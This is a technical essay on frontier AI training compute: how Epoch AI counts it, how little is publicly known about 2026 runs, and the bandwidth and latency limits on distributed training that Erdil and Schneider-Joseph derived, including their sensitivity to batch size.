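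Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute in eight months. At that point, tripling it would double total training compute, so developers could no longer improve models this way with little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that shortages of good data or of problems for reinforcement learning might be harder to overcome.

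### Whether reinforcement learning counts

Leaving post-training out of the compute figure for a run made almost no difference when it was 1% of the total, but can halve the figure once post-training approaches the size of pretraining. Epoch AI counts all the compute in a model's final training run, including reinforcement learning, but others often quote pretraining alone.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some of them, which takes the usual six. The total depends on how many attempts the developer generated and how many it discarded, and companies rarely publish these numbers.

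This reflects an older disagreement about whether to count the compute used to generate training data. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero out of its main trend partly because most of the compute went into generating the games it learned from. Lohn and Musser likewise left out the compute for generating or preparing data. A language model that writes thousands of solutions to mathematics problems and learns from the correct ones is doing much the same thing as AlphaGo Zero, so a consistent rule would count this compute for both or for neither.

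Synthetic data creates a similar problem when a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The question comes up in practice. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

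The compute total for a training run excludes experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 than on developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

Whether Grok 4 used more training compute than Grok 3 may depend on whether reinforcement learning is counted. When xAI presented Grok 4, it showed the two models with the same amount of pretraining. If that is right, their training compute differs only in reinforcement learning, and the record for pretraining compute alone did not grow after February 2025.

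It also affects what the 2028 forecast means. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated their limit for a run in which all the chips work on one batch and combine their results before the next step. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning requires less coordination, because separate copies of the model can work on separate problems. A run could therefore pass 2e28 FLOP in total while the part subject to the limit used much less.

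### What outsiders can know about 2026

The trend cannot be observed after mid-2025, because the developers most likely to have exceeded the largest known run have published nothing that would show whether they did. The largest known run is therefore only a lower bound on the largest run. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, when the 4.2×-a-year trend line had reached about 2.6e27. If Grok 4 really were the largest, growth since Gemini Ultra would have averaged about 2.3× a year and the trend would be broken.

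In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Readers can easily miss this because Epoch AI still gives growth of 5× a year in the present tense. It also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, so the company could have kept its largest runs on the trend without giving them a bigger share of its chips. GPT-5 suggests that it may not have chosen to do so.

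The lack of data comes partly from how outsiders estimate compute. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known, and the average error was a factor of 2.2. For one of them, DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true value. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering. Its table therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the leading models are now reasoning models, so this method of last resort can't be used for them.

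Companies sometimes give hints about training compute. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). From comments like this, Epoch AI could only estimate that the run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For other models, Epoch AI has to rely on leaks or statements that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

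There are few estimates for any 2026 model. The most specific comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he puts the pretraining of a leading 2026 model at 1.3e27 FLOP, and thinks this is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 4.2× line gives about 1.8e27 FLOP for mid-2026, so a run of 1.3e27 would be close to the trend and would mean average growth of about 3.7× a year since Gemini Ultra.

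Nesov infers his figure from how large a model each year's chips can serve at a reasonable speed and how much compute a leading developer could devote to training it. This gives a model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters, which at 1.3e27 FLOP would have trained on roughly 170 trillion tokens. No developer has confirmed any of these numbers. His estimates also tend to be higher than Epoch AI's. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, his reasoning implies nearly 2e26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.8e25.

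In late 2025, You told Transformer that there would probably be no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. The 4.2× line reaches that size in January 2026, so his forecast put pretraining at least a year behind the line. If Nesov's estimate is correct, that forecast is already wrong. Both are well-informed outsiders, and no public evidence settles which of them is right.

The only hardware figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that 100,000 Nvidia GPUs trained the model, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A compute estimate also needs the type of chip, the length of the run and the utilization. If the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with a maximum of 2.5e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and ran at 40% utilization for three months,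 the total would be about 8e26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 but far below the trend line. Training for six months would double the total, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic could double it again to about 3e27, slightly above the line, so the GPU count alone doesn't show whether the trend has held.

Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have passed 1e26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027 if trends continue. Grok 3 was the first in its data to do so, in February 2025. Checking this forecast at the end of 2026 will also require estimates for models whose developers haven't disclosed their training compute.

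A training run could physically reach the trend line at the end of 2026. It would need 4e27 FLOP, which about 1.3 million H100s could do in three months at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

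## Why moving data limits efficient training

Millions of chips can train one model efficiently only if data reaches them fast enough. Using more chips for the same job increases the data traffic relative to the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run can get before moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Memory traffic and network traffic

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer stores its parameters in grids of numbers, called matrices, and each token enters the layer as a list of numbers. To process many tokens at once, a chip multiplies one of the layer's matrices by a matrix containing the tokens' lists. The paper simplifies each layer to two such multiplications.

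The chip has to read both matrices from its memory before multiplying them and write the result back afterwards. How long this takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 1e15 multiply-accumulates a second (each is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as two FLOP), but its memory can move only 3.35e12 bytes in that time. To run at full speed, the chip must do about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves.

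Large matrices easily meet this requirement. Multiplying two matrices with *d* rows and *d* columns takes *d*³ multiply-accumulates but moves only 3*d*² numbers. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth and the data only to a quarter, so small matrices need more data per operation. On the H100, matrices need at least about 900 rows and columns to meet the requirement.

Traffic between chips follows the same pattern, but over slower connections. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) lists a bandwidth for each H100 of 900 gigabytes a second within a server (a node) of eight, over Nvidia's NVLink, but only 100 gigabytes a second between nodes, over a network called InfiniBand. An H100 therefore exchanges data with its own memory over 30 times faster than with GPUs in other nodes.

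Chips can avoid much of the delay from this traffic by fetching the next data while they work on the current data, but only if the transfer takes less time than the arithmetic. When the transfer takes longer, training becomes what the online guide *How to Scale Your Model* calls "communication bound", and speed no longer rises in proportion to the number of chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

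Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups work separately until the end of the step, then add together their gradients, the parameter changes each has calculated. Every copy receives about two numbers per parameter at each step, however few tokens it has processed. With more copies, each therefore does less arithmetic but receives about the same amount of data.

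Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices within a layer into blocks and gives each chip a block. Each chip then has only part of each sum, so the chips have to exchange and add their partial results after every one or two multiplications. Because this is the most frequent communication in training, developers usually keep it within a node. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism because its H800 chips, which complied with export rules, had less than half the NVLink bandwidth of an H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

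Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages on different chips, and each stage passes its results for each token to the next. This moves little data, but the later stages are idle until the earlier ones finish. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 18% of the time. A newer schedule fills the gaps with calculations that no other stage is waiting for, and can eliminate the idle time if there are about twice as many microbatches as stages.

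Expert parallelism works only for sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a sparse model has several alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to one or a few of them, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so the chips have to send each token to its experts and then send the results on to the next layer.

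| Method | What it divides | Total traffic per step is roughly proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Parameters × copies of the model |
| Tensor | The matrices in a layer | Tokens × layers × width of the model × square root of the number of blocks |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Tokens × width of the model × stages |
| Expert | The experts in a layer | Tokens × width of the model × layers |

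Combining the methods moves less data than relying on one, because the number of chips is the product of the separate divisions, while the total traffic is only the sum of the traffic from each. Falcon-180B, for example, trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64 copies of the model, 8 pipeline stages and 8 tensor blocks, according to Epoch AI's companion article.

If network bandwidth were the only constraint, the most efficient way to make a dense run's cluster 10,000 times larger would be to use 10 times as many copies, 10 times as many stages and 100 times as many tensor blocks. Tensor parallelism grows fastest because its traffic rises only with the square root of the number of blocks. A large enough run therefore has to spread tensor parallelism across many nodes, and the connections between nodes are slow.

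### Why larger runs mean smaller pieces

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 times as much compute in the same three months. With the same chips, the cluster must be 100 times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model has only 10 times as many parameters. If the batch size stays the same, each batch requires 10 times as much arithmetic, divided among 100 times as many chips. Each chip therefore does a tenth as much work per step.

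The developer can't make up for this by running several gradient steps at once, because each step has to follow the last. Layers also have to run in order. A pipeline can keep them all busy, but only by splitting the batch into more pieces. As the run grows, the multiplications on each chip get smaller until memory or the network can no longer supply data fast enough.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured this effect at a much smaller scale. They kept the batch at 32 text sequences and increased the number of nodes from 2 to 32, choosing the best division of the work at each size. Utilization fell from 40% to under 15%.

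Their model had 7 billion parameters, so with 256 GPUs, each GPU did only about a hundredth as much arithmetic per step as in Meta's Llama 3 run. Utilization can therefore fall sharply on a few hundred GPUs if the job is small, even though a large job can keep it high on 16,000.

In another test, Fernandez and colleagues kept the work per GPU constant while increasing the cluster from 128 to 2,048 GPUs. They used a form of data parallelism in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. Throughput per GPU fell by 37%, while power use per GPU fell by only 6%. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised throughput by 53%, which shows that much of the loss came from how they had divided the work. The theoretical limit therefore has to assume the best possible division.

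### The formula for the largest efficient run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph start with the smallest multiplication that a chip can do without waiting for data. It applies a *d′* × *d′* block of parameters to *b′* tokens. The network determines how small *d′* can be, and memory usually determines *b′*.

They then divide the run as finely as these minimums allow. Each layer becomes a separate pipeline stage, and each expert gets its own chips. Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into blocks of *d′* by *d′*. The pipeline needs at least two microbatches per layer to stay full, and data parallelism divides the batch further until each chip handles *b′* tokens at a time. Multiplying the four divisions together gives the largest number of chips that can work efficiently:

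chips = (*b* × *P*) / (4 × *L* × *E* × *d′*² × *b′*)

Here *b* is the number of tokens in a batch, *P* the number of parameters, *L* the number of layers and *E* the number of experts per layer, which is 1 for a dense model.

If each chip does *C* multiply-accumulates a second for *t* seconds, the cluster completes chips × *C* × *t* of them. The Chinchilla rule requires 60 × *P*² / *E*, which for a dense model is the familiar 120 × *P*² FLOP. The number of chips that can work efficiently rises in proportion to *P*, but the work rises with its square. Above a certain model size, the chips therefore can't finish in time. Setting the two amounts equal gives that size, and with it the largest efficient run:

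*T* = 1 / (960 × *E*) × [ (*b* / *L*) × (*C* × *t*) / (*d′*² × *b′*) ]²

The result, *T*, is in multiply-accumulates, and doubling it gives FLOP. The number 960 combines the constants from the earlier steps. Larger batches raise the limit because they provide more work to divide among the chips, while extra layers lower it because they add steps that must run one after another.

### The limit for H100s

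For the worked example, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each node of eight H100s as a single chip, because the connections between nodes are the slowest. Each node can do 3.96e15 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second and receive 2e11 numbers a second over the network.

For every group of *b′* tokens, the node does 6 × *d′*² × *b′* multiply-accumulates and receives 8 × *d′* × *b′* numbers from other nodes. The number of tokens cancels out, and the two take equal time when *d′* is 4/3 of the arithmetic speed divided by the network bandwidth:

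*d′* = 4 × 3.96e15 / (3 × 2e11) = 26,400

The smallest efficient block therefore has about 26,400 rows and 26,400 columns, or nearly 700 million parameters.

Memory speed sets the minimum number of tokens in a group. For each group, the node updates a running total of the gradient for every parameter in the block by reading the old total and writing the new one. The group needs enough tokens that the arithmetic for each parameter takes at least as long as this read and write. The node's memory can read 6.7e12 numbers a second while writing as many, so the minimum, *b′*, is 3.96e15 / 6.7e12, or about 591 tokens.

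The remaining inputs are a batch size of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a training time of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. In that time, a node could do about 3.1e22 multiply-accumulates, enough for 7.6e10 of these smallest multiplications. Multiplying 7.6e10 by *b* / *L*, which is 40,000, gives 3.0e15. Squaring that and dividing by 960 gives 9.6e27 multiply-accumulates, or about 2e28 FLOP.

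The same equations imply that such a run would use a cluster of about 307,000 nodes, or 2.5 million GPUs working at their full rated speed. The cluster would hold about 34 copies of the model, each split into 100 pipeline stages, with each matrix spread over about 91 nodes. It would have to complete eight gradient steps every second for three months.

The example differs most from current practice in tensor parallelism, which it extends over more than 700 GPUs, whereas developers normally confine it to the eight GPUs of one node. A slow network can reduce throughput even at much smaller scales. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) simulates a model the size of GPT-3 on up to about 8,000 GPUs. With a network running at 100 gigabits per second, ideal throughput was up to 9.7 times the simulated throughput. At 800 gigabits per second, throughput was much closer to ideal.

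### What the full simulation found

The formula leaves out many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked it with their simulator, which models several levels of memory within each GPU as well as the network. They measured how fast real GPUs run when they heat up under sustained work, and lowered the simulated speeds to match. The simulated limits are the points where utilization drops below 80% of a single GPU's.

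| GPU, oldest first | Formula, dense model | Simulation, dense model | Simulation, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 FLOP | 3e27 FLOP | 2e27 FLOP |
| A100 | 3e28 FLOP | 3e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
| H100 | 2e28 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |

The close match for dense models shows that the formula's simplifications cause little error. It isn't independent evidence for the limit, because both calculations rest on the same account of training. The simulator increases batch size and the number of layers as runs get larger. Under its rules, a run of 2e28 FLOP would have batches of about 27 million tokens and nearly 600 layers. The ratio of batch size to layers is still close to that in the worked example, and the formula depends on these two quantities only through their ratio.

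The formula divides by the number of experts, which would by itself lower the limit for sparse models, but the simulator also assumes that batches can grow with the square root of that number, which exactly cancels the division. For a given amount of compute, the simulator's rules also give sparse models fewer layers, which raises the limit. The advantage of sparse models on the A100 and H100 thus depends partly on the assumption about batches, which the authors consider poorly supported.

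Adding GPUs can still speed up a training run past the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would then run at roughly half the utilization and finish about five times faster. "Cliff" is therefore a strong word for the loss of efficiency at 2e28 FLOP, at least until delays that extra bandwidth can't remove become the main problem.

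### Why the H100 has a lower limit than the A100

It seems odd that a newer and faster GPU should have a lower limit. The reason is that *d′* and *b′* both grow with arithmetic speed, since a faster chip needs a larger piece of work to stay busy while it waits for the same data. Substituting their formulas into the main one shows that the limit is proportional to

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

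In the paper's figures, a node of H100s has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed, 2 times the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth of a node of A100s. The extra bandwidth raises the limit about 75-fold, but the faster arithmetic lowers it about 100-fold, so the H100's limit is about three-quarters of the A100's.

Measurements on real clusters show the same imbalance. Fernandez and colleagues ran the same job on A100 and H100 GPUs, using the best division of the work for each, and utilization was 60% on the A100 and 41% on the H100. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but the links within a node have only 1.5 times the bandwidth.

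An H100 at 41% of its rated speed still does about twice as much work as an A100 at 60%, so the limit doesn't make the A100 the better choice for a large run. The limit is only the point where some of a chip's speed starts to go to waste, and a faster chip can reach it sooner and still finish first.

Even old, slow chips can have high limits. Erdil and Besiroglu ran the simulator for the GTX 580, the gaming GPU on which researchers trained AlexNet in 2012. The simulator gave a limit of 1e26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A run that large would have needed 16 million GPUs, costing about $5 billion. Some of the inputs, including the network delays, were guesses.

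### What the model leaves out

Most of the simplifications make the limit too high. The simulated GPUs never fail and always compute and communicate at constant rates. Failures would be frequent in a cluster of millions of GPUs, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think developers could probably manage them. Epoch AI's companion article likewise treats them as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

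Assuming constant communication rates is also unrealistic. Traffic from different parts of a cluster can compete for the same links. *TRANSIT* (2026) cites research in which this affected up to about 36% of training jobs, with slowdowns of over 30% in some settings. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) adds that the same model and software can perform very differently depending on how engineers build the network and how traffic spreads across it. The formula uses peak bandwidth, which doesn't reflect this variation.

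The limit depends on the fourth power of network bandwidth, so small shortfalls in bandwidth matter. Zhao and colleagues count on 40 gigabytes a second from a connection rated at 50 in each direction, the same rating as in the H100 example. Reducing the network bandwidth in the formula by the same 20%, and changing nothing else, would lower the limit from 2e28 to about 8e27 FLOP. But chips also fall short of their rated arithmetic speed, which raises the limit and could offset some or all of this reduction.

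Attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, is also missing. It adds little arithmetic, but it can require a lot of extra data movement when a chip handles far fewer tokens at a time than a text sequence contains. In the worked example, a chip handles 591 tokens at a time, while Fernandez and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096. Attention could therefore add substantial data movement to a run near the limit.

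Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also make optimistic assumptions about sparse models, namely that each token goes to one expert per layer and that all experts are equally busy. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts chosen for it and one that all tokens share. To limit the traffic, its developers restricted each token's chosen experts to at most four nodes. Even so, managing communication occupied up to 20 of each GPU's processing units, which could otherwise have been doing arithmetic.

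Accounting for a few other omissions would raise the limit instead. Network switches can sum partial results in transit, which roughly halves the data that GPUs must exchange. If this worked for all tensor-parallel traffic, it would be equivalent to doubling the network bandwidth in the formula, which would raise the limit 16-fold.

Lower precision could also help. If 8-bit numbers replaced 16-bit ones everywhere, chips could calculate and move twice as many numbers a second, and the limit would rise fourfold. But if only the arithmetic sped up, the limit would fall 16-fold. DeepSeek-V3 is somewhere in between, because it sends tokens to experts in 8-bit precision but returns the results in 16-bit.

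Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs, on balance, to do worse than their model predicts. That expectation is reasonable for the hardware and methods they describe, but the switches and number formats show that 2e28 FLOP isn't a strict upper bound.

### How precise the estimate is

Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers quadruples the limit, and doubling *d′* divides it by 16. If the true ratio of batch size to layers were a third of the assumed value and *d′* were 1.5 times its assumed value, the limit would be about 45 times lower. Neither error would be large in an estimate for a model that nobody has built.

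The estimate's margin of an order of magnitude or two has to cover errors of this size. One order of magnitude gives a range from 2e27 to 2e29 FLOP, and two give 2e26 to 2e30. If the limit were at the lower end of the wider range, Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, would already be past it, but xAI hasn't published the utilization figures needed to check this.

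## The limit set by delay, and what "fundamental" means

Bandwidth sets the efficiency limit, and developers can get more of it by buying more chips, because each chip brings its own memory and network connections. But extra hardware doesn't remove latency, the minimum time that even the smallest communication or computation takes. Latency sets the paper's higher limit, at about 2e31 FLOP.

### Steps that must wait for one another

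The layers and the updates both have to run in order, but only four of the six matrix multiplications per layer in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model make other layers wait. Two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass produce results that another layer needs, while the other two calculate how to change the layer's own parameters. The shortest possible update is therefore a chain of four multiplications per layer. By a principle known as Amdahl's law, the run can't finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps, however many chips share the work.

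These delays hardly matter today. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took a GPU about a millisecond, while the delays are a few microseconds (millionths of a second). A whole update takes far longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates 6.2 seconds for Meta's Llama.

Unless its batches also grow, a larger run needs more updates in the same three months, which leaves less time for each one. Increasing the batch size brings sharply diminishing returns beyond a point called the critical batch size. At the efficiency limit, the run would already have to complete eight updates a second.

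### The largest run that delay allows

The derivation needs only the number of updates and the shortest time each can take. With 20 tokens per parameter, the number of updates is 20 × parameters / batch size. Each update takes at least 4 × layers × delay, where the delay is the minimum time for one multiplication and the communication that follows it. Multiplying the two gives the shortest possible training time:

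training time ≥ 80 × parameters × layers × delay / batch size

Solving for the number of parameters gives the largest model that can finish in time:

parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay)

In its companion article, Epoch AI works this out for a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. Each update is a chain of 480 multiplications and takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion updates fit into three months, enough for about 7.3 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that allows about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training such a model would take about 2e31 FLOP. The run would complete about 230 updates a second, over 1,400 times the rate estimated for Llama.

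Because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, doubling the delay cuts the limit to a quarter, as does doubling the number of layers or halving the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore treat this limit, like the efficiency limit, as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

*Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) had already put the minimum training time for a trillion-parameter model at about two weeks. With the inputs above, the formula gives only about six hours. The older figure is longer because it assumes that the GPUs work efficiently, which makes it more comparable to the efficiency limit.

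### Where the 9 microseconds come from

Half of the delay comes from the GPU. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications of different sizes on an A100, using Nvidia's standard software. Multiplications below a certain size all took about 4.5 microseconds, mostly because of the overhead of starting and finishing a calculation. Network delays are also on the order of microseconds, so they doubled the figure to 9 microseconds.

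That allowance for the network is fairly optimistic. A single message between two GPUs can take about 1 microsecond, but tensor parallelism needs an all-reduce, in which a group of GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total. The paper cites about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce within a node of eight GPUs. It also assumes a network whose delay doesn't grow with the number of GPUs taking part, but with common software the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

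Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* uses higher figures. It adds 9.2 microseconds for communication within a node to the 4.5 for the multiplication, for a total of 13.7. The total rises to about 50 when 16 groups of GPUs in different nodes have to combine their results. *NCCLbpf* (2026) reports a newer measurement that is also above 9 microseconds. With standard communication software, small messages took about 32 microseconds on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs.

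The table shows the latency limit for each of these delays, with the other inputs as in the worked example.

| Delay per multiplication | Basis | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 microseconds | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2e31 FLOP |
| 13.7 microseconds | Epoch AI, within a node | 7e30 FLOP |
| 32 microseconds | *NCCLbpf*, communication only | 1e30 FLOP |
| 50 microseconds | Epoch AI, between nodes | 5e29 FLOP |

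With the longest delay, the latency limit would be only about 25 times the efficiency limit, instead of a thousand times. But developers of runs this large would have a strong incentive to replace the standard software. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) already describes faster all-reduce programs for a system of 72 linked GPUs and measures how far they are from the theoretical minimum delay.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, Epoch AI estimated the limit at 6e31 FLOP with delays inside nodes and 7e30 with delays between them, with an overall range of 3e30 to 1e32. These figures roughly agree with 2e31, but partly because differences in assumptions offset one another. Epoch AI raised the limit by allowing nine months of training and batches of 60 million tokens, but lowered it by counting twice as many multiplications per layer and letting the number of layers grow with the model,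 to around 900. The agreement is also not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's analysis follows Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's.

### Why efficient training stops at a ninth of the limit

A run of 2e31 FLOP would finish in time only if most of its chips were idle. The fastest way to complete an update is to send the whole batch through the layers together. If each of 100 layers has its own chips, only one layer's chips are working at any moment, so 99% of the cluster is idle.

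Keeping every chip busy requires at least two microbatches per layer, and each chip does all six multiplications for every microbatch. Each update therefore has 12 consecutive multiplications per layer instead of 4, and each multiplication takes at least the minimum delay.

An efficient update therefore takes at least three times as long as the fastest possible one. A three-month run can then train only a third as many parameters, using a ninth of the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this lower latency limit at 3e30 FLOP. For ordinary H100 clusters, this limit doesn't change the forecast, because insufficient bandwidth reduces utilization at 2e28 FLOP, long before delay does.

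### Three meanings of "fundamental barrier"

The phrase "fundamental barrier" could mean three things in this debate:

- *Diminishing returns:* beyond some size, each extra chip adds less to the run.
- *A hard stop:* beyond some size, no number of chips can finish the run in time.
- *A limit of present technology:* the barrier holds for today's algorithms and hardware, but may move when they change.

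A limit of present technology can also be either a point of diminishing returns or a hard stop. The difference between those two is easiest to see by imagining a developer with unlimited money.

This developer could still complete a run of 2e29 FLOP, ten times the efficiency limit, in three months, but it would be more expensive than with perfect scaling. The model would have about three times as many parameters as one at the limit, so about three times as many GPUs could work on it efficiently. To finish on time, the developer would have to add more GPUs at falling utilization. If utilization falls as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect when bandwidth is the bottleneck, the run would need roughly 37 to 44 million H100s, compared with 25 million under perfect scaling. At the rental price they use, $3.50 an hour, the cost would rise from about $190 billion to around $300 billion.

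A run of 2e32 FLOP, ten times the latency limit, would need about three times as many updates as a run at the limit, and each update would still take at least 4.3 milliseconds. The run would last at least nine and a half months however much the developer spent, because once latency is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips halves their utilization.

The developer could still finish the run by training for longer. Epoch AI points out that nothing fundamental prevents this as long as the model fits in the GPUs' memory. The latency limit therefore rules out a run only if the training time is fixed, and the reasons to fix it are commercial.

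Training the model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter could also get past the latency limit, because it takes fewer updates. But this uses compute less efficiently, and when Epoch AI tested the idea in its model of the limit, the predicted performance improved only slightly.

Both barriers are also limits of present technology. Batch size and the number of layers are choices about how to train, and even the strict order of the updates comes from the training method. The delay is mostly due to engineering. A signal in optical fibre travels about 1.8 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so distance alone explains little of the delay between neighbouring machines.

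The efficiency limit depends even more on the choice of hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that specialised high-bandwidth connections already available in 2024 could allow efficient runs of about 10^30 FLOP, at which point latency would become the constraint. Latency is harder to improve, and according to Epoch AI's companion article, it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

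### What the three-year claim means

The three-year claim is about diminishing returns with present technology. The paper's abstract ties the three years to the size at which utilization begins to fall. The abstract mentions the latency limit in a separate sentence and gives no date for it, though the paper puts that limit about seven years away.

Epoch AI blurred this distinction in its companion article for a wider audience. The subtitle names both limits and adds that "we may hit these in ~3 years", but the article itself applies the three years only to 2e28 FLOP. A reader who saw only the subtitle could reasonably conclude that larger runs would become impossible around 2028.

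Calling the efficiency limit "fundamental" is still defensible if the word describes the limit's cause. Data movement, unlike hardware failures, would be a problem even with perfect GPUs, because dividing one calculation among many chips requires it. But most readers will take "fundamental barrier" to mean one that money can't overcome, and only the latency limit comes close to that.

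## Whether larger batches or shallower models move the limit

The efficiency limit and the latency limit both rise with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Nobody has trained a model near either limit, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to assume how batch size and the number of layers grow with compute. Changing only the assumption about batch size raises the efficiency limit from 2e28 FLOP to as much as 3e33. The best measurements suggest that batches can grow faster than the baseline assumes, but those measurements come from models thousands of times smaller than one at the limit.

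### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is a small sample of text, so the gradient calculated from it is a noisy estimate. When the batch is very small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step nearly twice as useful. The benefit shrinks as batches grow, because any two very large batches would give almost the same gradient, and doubling their size then doubles the arithmetic for almost no gain.

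McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for how much one step reduces the model's prediction error, or loss:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the gradient. When the batch is as large as the noise scale, a step makes half the maximum progress, which is the progress it would make with a perfectly accurate gradient.

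Over a whole run, the same relationship describes a trade-off between steps and data. The critical batch size is the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A batch one-fifth that size needs only 20% more data than the minimum, but six times the minimum number of steps.

McCandlish and colleagues say the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". For example, it covers only the next training step and assumes the best possible step size. But in tests on images, games and text, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The only language model they tested was a small recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer.

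A model can use larger batches as it improves because the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same. In these experiments, the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during training. Larger models had larger noise scales, but apparently only because they reached a lower loss.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that the closer a model's predictions are to the truth, the more text it takes to detect which way they are still wrong. They infer that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the error that better training could remove. According to the Chinchilla results, reducible loss falls with roughly the sixth root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow at the same rate. A hundred times more compute would allow batches about 2.2 times larger. This scaling is the baseline assumption behind the 2e28 figure.

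### Three laws for batch size

Two studies from 2024 found faster growth. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues) found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Under the Chinchilla rule, that means it grows with compute to the power of about 0.24. Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek found that the best batch size grows with compute to the power 0.33.

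The table shows the batch sizes that each formula gives, and the efficiency limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model produces with it.

| Law | Power of compute | Batch at 3e20 FLOP | Batch at 2e28 FLOP | Efficiency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 1.3 million tokens | 27 million | 2e28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 1.5 million tokens | 105 million | 3e30 FLOP |
| Bi and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.5 million tokens | 530 million | 3e33 FLOP |

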